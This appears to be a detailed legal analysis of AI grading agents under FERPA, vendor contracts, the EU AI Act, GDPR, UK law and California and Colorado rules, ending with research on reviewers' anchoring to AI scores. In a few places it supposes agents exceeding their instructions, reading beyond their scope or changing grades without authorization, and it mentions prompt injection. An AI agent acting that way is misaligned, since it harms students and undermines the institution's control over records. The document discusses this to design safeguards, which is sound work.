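An institution may share records without consent with school officials who have a legitimate educational interest in them. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* lists teachers, registrars and information systems specialists as school officials. Amendments described in the Federal Register (2008) extended the exception to contractors and other outside parties that meet several conditions. To see how these apply, suppose a vendor's agent marks one essay assignment in a course with 200 students and 12 assignments, using an access token that can read the whole gradebook.

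The vendor must perform an institutional service or function for which the institution would otherwise use employees. Marking essays clearly qualifies, but using the same essays to test the vendor's next product does not, because that testing is part of the vendor's own business.

The institution must also have direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains the records. The Congressional Research Service reports that, in the Education Department's view, a contract can establish this control, as can a provider's terms of service in some cases. The law firm Locke Lord (2021) gives the example of subpoenas, where the institution should manage the response instead of the vendor so that the student has a chance to object. The institution should also be able to choose which records an agent reads, decide how long the vendor keeps them, and switch the agent off.

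It is unclear whether a vendor is still under the institution's direct control if the vendor's agent doesn't follow instructions. One could argue that the condition concerns the company, which may be following its contract even when the model isn't doing what it was told, or that an institution doesn't control the use of its records if the vendor can't control its own model. No court or Department ruling appears to settle this. A narrowly scoped access token would help the institution on either reading, because it limits what the agent can reach whatever the model does.

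The broad token is most problematic under the condition of legitimate educational interest. Under U.S. Department of Education guidance, officials have such an interest if they need to see a record to do their job. The agent needs 200 essays and the rubric, but not the 2,200 scores on the other 11 assignments. The Department's regulations require "reasonable methods" to limit officials to the records they need, which can be technical controls or an effective administrative policy. An instruction telling the agent to ignore the other columns would be weak evidence of an effective policy, because agents often exceed their instructions. An LTI scope that shows the agent only its own columns would be better.

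An agent that looks for students at risk of failing might have a legitimate interest in the whole gradebook. The institution has to make this judgement for each task, even when the same vendor handles several. It also has to define "school official" and "legitimate interest" in its annual notice to students or parents. If the notice defines only employees as school officials, the institution should revise it before the agent starts work.

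Finally, the vendor may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them, and generally may not pass them on without consent. The Congressional Research Service reads this as barring the vendor from selling the records or using them for any other purpose. Training a general model on identifiable essays would therefore be hard to justify. However, FERPA lets vendors release properly de-identified data without consent, and there is no separate ban on training with it.

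A vendor often needs other companies to run its agent. Canvas's IgniteAI Agent, for instance, uses Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models, according to Constellation Research's *Instructure launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas, builds on Amazon Bedrock*. FERPA allows a vendor to share records on the institution's behalf if an exception covers each further disclosure and the institution has recorded who will receive the records and why. An agent could also redisclose records by accident, for example by putting a student's name into a web search or a classmate's mark into a feedback comment. The agent's tools have to block these accidental disclosures, because a list of approved companies won't prevent them.

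Sources disagree about whether the exception protects students well enough. Clarke (2026), in *Logged In, Left Behind*, objects that a school can use a contract clause to make a commercial AI platform a school official and then exercise little oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* defends the exception as a way to treat a vendor as the school's agent, much as a bank's website provider acts for the bank. The two positions overlap, since the Forum's defence assumes proper contracts and controls, and Clarke's complaint is largely that schools lack them.

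### Whether students can inspect prompts, drafts and logs

If an agent drafts a score of 14 out of 20 and the instructor changes it to 17, the gradebook shows 17, but the vendor may still hold the draft score, the model's written reasoning, a log of the agent's actions, and the prompt containing the essay. When a student asks to see an education record, the school must provide access within 45 days. It is unsettled whether this requirement covers the vendor's material.

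The argument against inspection relies on *Owasso*, where the Supreme Court associated "maintained" records with a filing cabinet in a records room or "a permanent secure database". A draft that the vendor deletes after a month is kept in neither. One could also compare it to a teacher's private notes.

The argument for inspection starts from the definition of education records, which covers information recorded in any way and held by a party acting for the institution. In testimony to Congress for the American Civil Liberties Union, Venzke (2025, *Statement of Cody Venzke*) argued that these records extend well beyond the central file, to emails and surveillance videos for example. The comparison with private notes is also weak, because the exclusion for such notes requires them to stay in their maker's sole possession, whereas the instructor has seen the draft and the vendor's staff may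 have access to the log.

A recent dispute over plans about students' gender identity supports the broader reading. Some schools had kept these plans outside the official student file. The Department stated in March 2025 that FERPA allows no distinction between such plans and records in the file. According to the Congressional Research Service, California's education department accepted in *Further Update Regarding FERPA* (2026) that parents could inspect the plans. By the same reasoning, a vendor couldn't deny a student access to an agent's logs merely because it stored them in a separate system.

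The case for letting someone inspect a record seems stronger if it is stored under a student's name or number. But no court or Department ruling appears to address AI prompts, drafts or reasoning, so the classifications below are predictions.

| Material | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Stored prompt containing the student's essay | Education record |
| Stored draft score, even if the instructor changed it | Education record |
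| Stored reasoning about the essay | Education record |
| Log entry showing which score the agent gave which student | Education record |
| Draft deleted as soon as the instructor acts | Not a record, because nobody maintains it |
| Server log of response times with no link to a student | Not a record |

An institution that accepts these predictions must be able to find the material. The trade publication VKTR recommends storing any output that becomes an education record in the LMS or SIS. Some vendors offer "zero data retention", meaning they keep no prompts or responses after the session. This reduces what a thief can steal, but the institution must then keep its own copy of anything it may need to explain a grade.

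If one prompt contains 30 students' essays, staff must remove the other 29 students' information before showing the prompt to a student who asks to inspect it. Marking each essay in a new session avoids this work and also limits prompt injection. The vendor must also be able to pause automatic deletion, because an institution may not destroy an education record while a request to inspect it is outstanding.

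FERPA gives students access to their records only when they ask. A student who doesn't know that an agent drafted a score has little reason to request the draft, and FERPA doesn't require the institution to mention it. But the institution must respond to reasonable requests to explain and interpret a record. It's unclear whether it must explain how the agent arrived at the score or only what the gradebook entry means.

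### Wrong records and disputed judgements

A student can ask the institution to amend a record that is inaccurate or misleading or violates the student's privacy. According to the eCFR, the institution must decide within a reasonable time and, if it refuses, tell the student about the right to a hearing. Someone with no direct interest in the outcome must conduct the hearing, and the written decision must be based solely on evidence presented there. A student who loses may add a statement of disagreement to the record. The institution must keep the statement as long as it keeps the disputed part of the record and include it whenever it discloses that part.

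The senators behind the law explained in 1974 that this right lets a parent use a hearing to correct an improperly recorded grade, but not to argue that the teacher should have given a higher one. The Education Department has long taken the same position, and a federal court in Texas agreed in *Tarka v. Cunningham* (1990). Students who dispute a teacher's judgement have to use the institution's grade-appeal procedure.

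The distinction is usually clear with a human grader, because the person judges the work and then records a number. An agent that does both can blur it. Suppose a rubric gives four points for citing three sources of any kind. The agent counts only books, finds one, and gives no points for sources. It then correctly enters its total of 14 out of 20, although the essay deserved 18.

| What the agent did | Can the student seek amendment under FERPA? |
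|---|---|
| Awarded 18 but entered 14 | Yes, the record is inaccurate |
| Gave 5, 4, 4 and 5 points but added them up to 16 | Very probably, since this is arithmetic |
| Misread the rubric, awarded 14 and entered 14 | Disputed |
| Read the rubric correctly but judged the argument harshly | No, this is a judgement |

The institution could argue that applying a rubric is part of grading. If a human instructor made the same mistake, it would be a poor grading decision, and the student would have to appeal it. On this view, the same is true when an agent does the marking, and the record correctly shows the mark awarded.

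The student could reply that the record is misleading even though the number matches the agent's decision. People who read the gradebook will assume that somebody assessed the essay under the published rubric and found it worth 14, when nobody did. Whether the rubric accepts websites and articles is also a matter of fact, and the instructor may agree with the student about it at once.

The student's argument is weakest if the instructor read the essay and approved the score of 14, because the instructor then adopted the agent's judgement. It is stronger if the instructor approved a batch unread, and strongest if the agent wrote the score on its own, because then no person made an academic judgement for a hearing officer to respect. There appears to be no ruling on this, and a hearing officer could reasonably side with the institution in all three cases.

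Institutions can agree, without waiting for a ruling, to correct any score if the agent's stated reason contradicts the rubric. This would probably take less time than a hearing. They should also check the rest of the class, since the agent may have made the same mistake with every essay. Students need to see the agent's reason, because they can't tell a misread rubric from harsh marking if the institution has kept only the score.

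### What FERPA lacks and how the Department enforces it

FERPA mainly governs who sees records, so it offers limited protection against an agent that changes them. If an agent enters a false grade without showing anything to an outsider, it hasn't made an unauthorized disclosure. The student can seek an amendment after noticing the error, but the regulations don't require schools to log old and new values or have a second person approve changes.

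Clarke notes that FERPA also has no clear cybersecurity requirements, even though schools rely on hundreds of online tools. Institutions must use reasonable methods to control access and check identities, but the regulations don't specify encryption, two-step login or how quickly access tokens should expire. They require institutions to record many disclosures, but not those to school officials, so an institution can comply without logging what a vendor's agent read.

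Students can't sue under FERPA itself. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that the act creates no rights that individuals can enforce under Section 1983, a federal civil-rights statute. Students may have claims under state law or a contract, and they can complain to the Education Department, normally within 180 days of learning of the violation. If the Department finds a violation, it tells the institution what to fix and gives it a reasonable time to comply. If the institution still doesn't comply, the Department can cut off federal funds. The Justice Department can also sue.

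If the Department finds that a vendor improperly redisclosed records, the institution that supplied them may not give that vendor access to identifiable student records for at least five years. This ban is the regulations' most direct penalty for vendors, and a university whose LMS vendor received one would have to replace the system.

According to Clarke, as of 2025 the Department had never imposed a financial penalty on an institution for violating FERPA. In March of that year, the White House ordered steps towards closing the Department, but it still uses its enforcement powers. The Congressional Research Service describes findings against California's education department in January 2026 and several Kansas school districts in April. These cases all concerned parents' access to information about gender identity, and none involved an AI agent.

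### The Department's letter to Instructure

The breach of Canvas in spring 2026 began when a support employee opened a malicious file. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) responded by writing directly to the chief executive of Instructure, the vendor of Canvas. Its letter, dated 12 May, said that outsiders had gained access to education records and that "violations of FERPA likely occurred". It also criticized the company for reportedly agreeing to pay a ransom. The Department asked Instructure to report by 25 May how many students were affected, what types of information had been disclosed, and what the company had done to prevent another incident.

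In an attached list, the Department requested much more, including Instructure's rules for granting and revoking access, evidence of regular access reviews, logs showing that the company checked system changes for security risks, and results of outside security tests. Under "Key Focus Areas for 2026", the Department asked for "AI Usage Policies", which it described as documentation of the risks of the company's adoption of AI.

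The Department now regards a vendor's AI policies as something it may ask for after a breach. An institution can ask for the same documents before it buys, when it still has some bargaining power. The Department didn't suggest that AI had caused the breach, however, and it didn't ask about IgniteAI by name. Its request for AI policies could refer to Instructure's products, to Instructure employees' use of AI, or to both. "Likely" is also weaker than a formal finding, and the letter doesn't specify whether Instructure or its customers had violated the law.

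### Stricter state laws and children under 13

State laws fill some of FERPA's gaps, mainly for schools rather than universities. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) regulates vendors directly. As Clarke explains, it forbids them to sell students' personal information or use it for targeted advertising, and requires reasonable security. In California, the vendor of a school grading agent would have these duties even if its contract with the school omitted them. The act covers services designed for schools up to grade 12, so it wouldn't normally protect university students.

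Connecticut's student-data law, which the Congressional Research Service cites as an example of stricter state rules, requires a school board to have a written contract with any company that receives student data. The contract must explain how parents can review the data and correct errors, and how the board can have the data deleted. For a grading agent, the correction process should cover wrong scores in the vendor's files as well as in the gradebook. Clarke counts more than 13 states with student-privacy laws that supplement FERPA, so a vendor's standard national contract may not be enough.

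The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) generally requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. It matters most if children type into the company's product themselves. If a teacher uploads a scanned essay, the company gets the information from the teacher, and COPPA may not apply even though FERPA does. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf when the company uses the data only for education.

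COPPA can have more serious consequences for a vendor than FERPA. In 2023, the education company Edmodo agreed to a court order after the government alleged that it had collected children's data without proper consent. Clarke reports that the order required Edmodo to delete AI models and algorithms trained on the unlawfully collected data. A vendor that trains a grading model on young children's essays without proper consent could have to delete the model as well as the essays.

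### Checking a contract clause by clause

Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) took effect on 14 July and is part of the company's contract with schools (kindergarten to grade 12). A high-school district might want to use it for an agent that reads essays in Canvas and enters scores after a teacher approves them.

Clause B.2 makes Anthropic a school official, and the district acknowledges that the company has a legitimate educational interest in the student data it receives. These terms use FERPA's language, but they don't show that the agent needs every record its token can reach. The district still has to limit the token to the records the agent needs and check its annual FERPA notice.

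Under clause B.3, Anthropic processes personal data only to provide or maintain the service and according to the district's documented instructions, unless a law requires otherwise. The district also acknowledges that it has direct control, but the instructions are more useful than this acknowledgement. The district should therefore write them in detail, naming the courses, assignments and types of record that the agent may use.

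Clause B.4 bars Anthropic from selling personal data or using it for purposes the contract doesn't allow. The permitted purposes include maintaining the service's quality and fixing errors. The agreement has no separate clause on training models. Sparks reports that Anthropic pledged not to train on teachers' inputs or outputs in Claude for Teachers, but a district should get that promise in its own contract. Instructure's *IgniteAI Features Supplement* expressly requires the company to get written consent before using customer content for training. Anthropic's agreement also excludes de-identified data from its definition of student data, so the district should ask how the company may use de-identified data.

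Clause C lets Anthropic add another company to process the data. The district has 15 days after the notice to object on reasonable privacy or security grounds, or it is deemed to agree. If the notice is sent in July, that period could easily end before anyone in the district reads it. If the district does object, the two sides must look for a solution in good faith, but the clause doesn't expressly let the district cancel. The district should ask for that right and give Anthropic an address that staff check all year.

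Clause D covers parents' requests to see or correct data. Anthropic will generally respond within 45 days of the district's request, but FERPA gives the district only 45 days from the parent's request. If a parent asks on 1 October and the district contacts Anthropic on 6 October, a reply on 20 November would meet Anthropic's target but miss the legal deadline of 15 November. Under the clause, Anthropic will take reasonable steps to meet a shorter legal deadline if the district gives written notice. The district could send that notice when it signs and ask for replies within 20 days.

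Clause E and its schedule are much more specific than FERPA. They include encryption, two-step login for systems that process customer data, annual security tests and logs of employees' access. These logs cover what Anthropic's staff do in Anthropic's systems and won't necessarily show which scores the agent changed in Canvas, so the district needs its own audit log. Clause F gives the district access to outside auditors' reports and lets it conduct an audit at its own expense, normally no more than once a year. That audit would check Anthropic's controls and compliance with the agreement, but not whether the agent marks essays accurately.

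Clause G requires Anthropic to report a security breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it. The definition of a security breach includes the alteration of personal data only if it results from a breach of Anthropic's own security. If the agent uses a valid token to give 30 students the wrong scores, the clause probably doesn't require a report, because no one has breached Anthropic's security.

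Clause H requires Anthropic to delete the district's data within 30 days of the contract's end, with some exceptions, and to return a copy if the district asks within that period. The district should first export whatever it needs to explain past grades, and tell Anthropic about any pending requests from parents.

The agreement is a reasonable starting point on privacy and security, but its main weakness for this use is that it says little about an agent's actions. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) covers these more fully. The American Federation of Teachers created the academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The standard defines features that can take actions for a user, and forbids AI from making decisions for teachers and students without allowing meaningful human review or prior approval. It counts prompts, memory files and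 outputs tied to a student as student data, and bars providers from training models on student data, even if de-identified.

Microsoft was the only company that had signed the standard when it appeared in September 2026. According to K-12 Dive, districts could add it to existing Microsoft contracts from 1 November without renegotiating them. Fortune (2026) reports that districts that do so can cancel their contracts and seek damages if the company breaks the rules. FERPA gives them neither remedy. But the standard covers only products designed and marketed primarily for education. It would not cover a general-purpose assistant that a teacher connects to Canvas, even if the assistant did the same work.

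A district using Anthropic's agreement could ask for similar terms on human approval and for notice before the company changes the model behind the agent. To close the gap in clause G, the district could also ask Anthropic to notify it within 48 hours of learning that the agent had created, changed or deleted a record without authorization, even if no one had breached the company's security.

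## Complying with rules on automated decisions in Europe, the UK and US states

Unlike FERPA, which restricts who may see a student's record, two EU laws restrict whether software may decide the grades in it. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose, and gives duties to both the company that makes a system and the institution that uses it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions that software makes without a person. Whether a teacher approves each grade can determine whether this restriction applies, but it has little effect on how the AI Act classifies the agent.

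### When the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but sets strict requirements for them. The amended text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes (which includes grading), assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The Act also covers companies outside the EU, such as US vendors, if they sell their systems there.

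The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system that grades quizzes or essays as high-risk if the marks contribute to a final result, even if the system only proposes grades. A system that gives feedback on practice work is not high-risk unless a teacher also uses its progress reports to set grades at the end of term.

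In the Commission's view, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person must approve its output, because approval doesn't change the system's purpose. On this reading, Canvas's Grading Assistance would be high-risk for any EU coursework that counts toward a grade, even though instructors can ignore its suggested scores.

The Commission would assess linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a grading system remains high-risk even if its work is divided among several agents. Separating the model that reads essays from the program that writes grades is still a good defence against manipulation.

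### The exceptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

A provider, the Act's term for the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, can exempt a system on the high-risk list if it meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
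- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it before releasing the system and must also register the system. The Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly. A preparatory task may supply general information, such as the relevant rules, but not a recommendation on the case. A suggested essay score is a recommendation, so producing one doesn't count as a preparatory task.

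The first four rows below follow the Commission's examples, while the others are inferences from them.

| Task | Class under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a score for an essay that counts | High-risk |
| Averaging existing marks with fixed weights | Exempt |
| Copying details from applicants' transcripts into a standard form | Exempt |
| Flagging unusual marks for a person to review | Exempt |
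| Entering marks that a teacher has already decided | Probably exempt |
| Deciding whether earlier study qualifies a student for a higher-level course | Probably high-risk |
| Lifting a payment hold after the money arrives | Probably not on the list |

These classifications assume that the agent does nothing else. They may not hold for an agent that averages marks and also decides whether to excuse a missed quiz, because that decision is more than a calculation.

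No exception applies if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance or behaviour. The draft is unclear about how often this happens in education. One paragraph notes that education systems will often profile students and then appears to class them all as high-risk, yet the draft also exempts several education tools. The most sensible reading is that only tools that don't profile anyone can be exempt.

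The Commission exempts a tool that flags unusual patterns in teachers' grading, but in a recruitment example it treats evaluating the recruiters as profiling. A college that used the grading tool to appraise its lecturers might therefore lose the exemption.

The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment until 23 July 2026, and the final version may differ. The e-Assessment Association, a professional body for digital assessment, objected in *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* that regulation should distinguish between uses. The objection has some force, since the draft puts a quiz worth 2% of a course in the same risk class as a final exam. But an agent that marks every quiz in a course can change the final grade, so exempting small assessments one by one would leave a large gap in the rules.

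### What changes on 2 December 2027

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, including education. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies had published only one standard by October 2026, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

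Institutions should negotiate with vendors before the new rules take effect. A three-year contract that starts in January 2027 will run for about two years under those rules, so it should specify who will supply the documents, logs and training the rules require. Institutions must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use these systems, although the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level.

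### The institution's duties

The Act calls an institution that uses an AI system a deployer, which has fewer duties than a provider. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* explains that an institution can accidentally become a provider by changing the purpose of a general-purpose AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk.

If a department connects an ordinary AI assistant to its LMS and has it mark exams, the university may need a quality management system, a formal conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database. The assistant's maker would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Few universities could meet these duties alone, which is another reason to control which agents instructors connect to the gradebook.

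Logging is the first duty that affects records directly. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and institutions must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short. If an agent marks an exam wrongly on 10 January, the minimum period ends on 10 July, and the log may be gone by the time the student notices the error in the autumn, when applying for a master's degree. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out which events the logs must capture, such as those that help identify risks and monitor the system. These requirements don't expressly include the old and new value of every grade, so a log that complies with the Act may still be inadequate for an audit.

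The rules split responsibility for human oversight between the system's provider and the institution using it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, override its output, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The institution must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them enough support.

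The EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every grade. It requires two people to check a result only for certain biometric identification systems. An agent that enters grades without approval could therefore comply with the Act if trained staff monitor it and can intervene, but it might still break the GDPR.

Institutions must also tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which FERPA doesn't require. Institutions that have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Public institutions have to check that the system is in the EU database and can't use it if it isn't.

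Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use the system. They must describe which groups it may affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Tests of whether the agent marks second-language writers more harshly than others would be useful evidence for the assessment.

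### When software alone decides a grade

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (2017) that exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, so the regulation covers marking.

There are three exceptions, but all are difficult to use for grading. The first applies when the decision is necessary for a contract with the student, but necessity is hard to argue when teachers could do the marking. The second is the student's explicit consent, which must be freely given, so the institution would have to offer human marking to anyone who refused. The third applies when EU or national law authorizes the decision with suitable safeguards. When an institution relies on a contract or consent, the student can still demand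 human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

European privacy regulators give university admissions as an example of a significant decision. A final grade that determines whether a student can continue a degree seems comparable, while a single quiz score probably isn't. But if an agent marks all the work in a course and the instructor submits the total without checking it, no person has really decided the final grade.

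The *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 shows why having a human formally make the decision may not be enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts, and a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise people would lose the law's protection whenever one company calculated a score and another acted on it.

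The case involved two companies and a loan, so applying it to a teacher and an agent in one university requires some interpretation. Regulators' guidance supports the comparison because it requires the person involved to have real influence rather than a token role. The table applies both laws to three ways of grading an exam that counts.

| Arrangement | Solely automated under the GDPR? | Class under the AI Act |
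|---|---|---|
| The agent enters grades alone | Yes | High-risk |
| A teacher approves a batch unread | Probably | High-risk |
| A teacher marks first and the agent flags unusual marks | No, if the teacher reconsiders the flagged work | Probably exempt |

In the second arrangement, the teacher has the authority to change a grade but doesn't use it. A log showing that someone approved 200 grades in 40 seconds would make it hard for the university to claim that the teacher used that authority. It is less clear what a court would decide if the teacher read every essay but nearly always accepted the agent's score. The university could point to the reading, and the student could argue that the teacher drew strongly on the score. How often reviewers notice an agent's errors would be important evidence.

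The third arrangement is the safest legally, but only if the agent only checks marks. The Commission allows a checking tool to show how a mark differs from earlier ones, but not to propose a new assessment. An agent that reports "this answer got 52, but similar answers got about 60" could qualify for the exemption. One that re-marks the answer and recommends 60 probably couldn't, and one that changes the mark clearly couldn't.

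In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill on data law that would reword Article 22. Institutions should check its progress before designing a process around the current text.

### What an explanation has to contain

When Article 22 covers a decision, the GDPR also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. It said a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but that explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome might help.

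For the essay whose sources the agent miscounted, this could mean telling the student that the agent counted only one source, and that three would have raised the score from 14 to 18. The student can check both claims against the essay and the rubric, but couldn't do so with only a list of model settings.

A language model's stated reason for a score may sound convincing without being what produced the score, and the Court requires an account of what was actually done. Having an ordinary program add up the points, as in the design for resisting manipulation, makes only the arithmetic certain, and how the model scored each criterion is still partly unknown. If the model says an essay lost points for missing sources, scoring the essay again with those sources added would test that explanation.

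A vendor can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Institutions should therefore have contracts that require the vendor to help explain decisions.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person helped make. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the right applies when an institution bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision significantly affects someone, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A student whose teacher approved the agent's score might therefore have a right to an explanation under the AI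 Act but not under Article 22 of the GDPR.

It is unclear when this right begins. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it may already apply. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed part, so the right would be difficult to enforce before December 2027.

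### The disputed grades of 2020

Regulators faced similar questions about automated grading in 2020, when governments and exam bodies cancelled exams because of the pandemic and used statistical models to grade students instead. These models were not AI agents, but they affected far more students than any known grading agent has.

In England, teachers submitted a predicted grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then had exam boards adjust the grades with a model based largely on each school's past results and its students' earlier attainment. If 10% of a school's past students had failed a subject, the model would start with two fails for a class of 20, and the lowest-ranked students would get them. Grades in small classes depended more on teachers' predictions because there was too little data for the model.

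Nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted. After protests, the authorities abandoned the grading model on 17 August, four days after publishing the results, and let students keep whichever grade was higher.

Ofqual maintained that its grading process wasn't automated decision-making because teachers and exam-board staff took part. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, reported that position and reminded organizations of the legal limits on automated decisions, but it appears never to have ruled publicly on whether Ofqual was right. Ofqual's argument would be weaker under *SCHUFA*, because the model largely determined many of the grades, whatever people had done beforehand. But the EU court decided that case after Brexit, so it doesn't bind UK courts.

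The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school-leaving diploma taken in many countries, calculated its 2020 grades from coursework marks, teachers' predictions and schools' past data. Norway's data protection authority went further than the ICO and in August 2020 sent the IB a draft order to correct the grades. It considered them unfair and inaccurate because they relied partly on how other students at the school had done. The IB revised its results later that month, raising some grades and lowering none.

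The Norwegian objection would apply even if a teacher had approved every grade. The same objection could apply to an agent that scores an essay using the student's school, postcode or earlier marks, so the agent should receive only the essay and the rubric.

### AI marking and data law in the UK

Ofqual regulates the organizations that award qualifications such as GCSEs and A-levels. In April 2024, it told them that using AI as the only marker of a student's work doesn't comply with its rules, which require human judgement in marking. It also cited the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It was more open to other uses, such as checking the quality of human marking. Under this position, approving a batch of an agent's marks unread is unlikely to count as human judgement. Awarding organizations should check for later guidance before a new exam season.

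Ofqual's rules don't cover university degrees, where the main limit is data-protection law. The UK relaxed that law when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. An organization no longer has to fit one of three exceptions to make a significant decision by automated means, but it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. It must also tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

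A UK university could therefore have an agent enter final grades without human involvement more easily than an EU university could. The UK still sets stricter conditions for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. An agent that decides whether to excuse late work on the basis of a medical note would use such data, though one that marks a chemistry exam may never do so.

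The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Approving a batch unread probably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement here either. This arrangement may be unlawful in the EU, but it may be lawful in the UK if the university provides the safeguards. A university that wrongly counts unread approval as meaningful human involvement could break the law simply by not telling students how to contest their grades.

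### California and Colorado

California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses already using it for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover admission to academic programmes, suspension and expulsion, and educational credentials such as a degree, diploma or certificate. They don't list course grades, so an agent that marks an essay is probably not covered, but one that decides whether someone has earned a professional certificate probably is.

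Even then, the rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who approves certificates without reading them wouldn't qualify. A business covered by the rules must give notice before using the technology and explain its use on request. It generally has to let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

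Most California students won't benefit from the state's rules on automated decisions, because the underlying law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds. It doesn't cover public schools, public universities or most non-profit colleges, but it could cover a large for-profit college or a company that sells online certificates.

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 that covered decisions with a significant effect on "education enrollment or an education opportunity". Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower act, Senate Bill 26-189, which still covers education and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new act requires notice that an automated system is in use, an explanation when the outcome is unfavourable, and an opportunity to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

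Whether a grade can count as a decision about an education opportunity is debatable. A weekly quiz score probably can't, but the case is much stronger for a final grade that automatically removes a student from a nursing programme, because the student loses a place as well as marks. Colorado's law isn't limited to for-profit businesses, so it may apply to private non-profit universities that California's rules leave out. A public university is less certain to count as doing business in the state, so one that plans to let an agent make such decisions should get legal advice on that point first.

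## Making human approval of grades effective

The usual way to keep a person in charge of grades is to have an instructor approve the agent's proposed grades. Instructure promotes Canvas's Grading Assistance as a tool that leaves instructors "the final decision-makers". How well approval protects students depends on how many of the agent's errors the instructor notices and corrects, which an institution can measure. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail and therefore needs testing like any other.

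### Why reviewers let wrong marks through

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. A marker who would have given an essay 68 might give it 62 after seeing a suggested grade of 55, whether the suggestion came from a person or an AI agent. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong score, or to overlook a missing page because the agent didn't mention it.

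The main experiment on teachers is in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). In it, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and half that an AI system had. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark.

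| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 3 points too high | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the suggested grade was too low, teachers left a larger error if they thought the suggestion came from AI. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, while the raw averages differ by 14%. When the suggested grade was too high, its source made no significant difference. Teachers left an average error of 1.81 points in these lenient grades, which is more than half of the original error and more than they left in the harsh ones, so the table doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that teachers correct lenient AI grades well.

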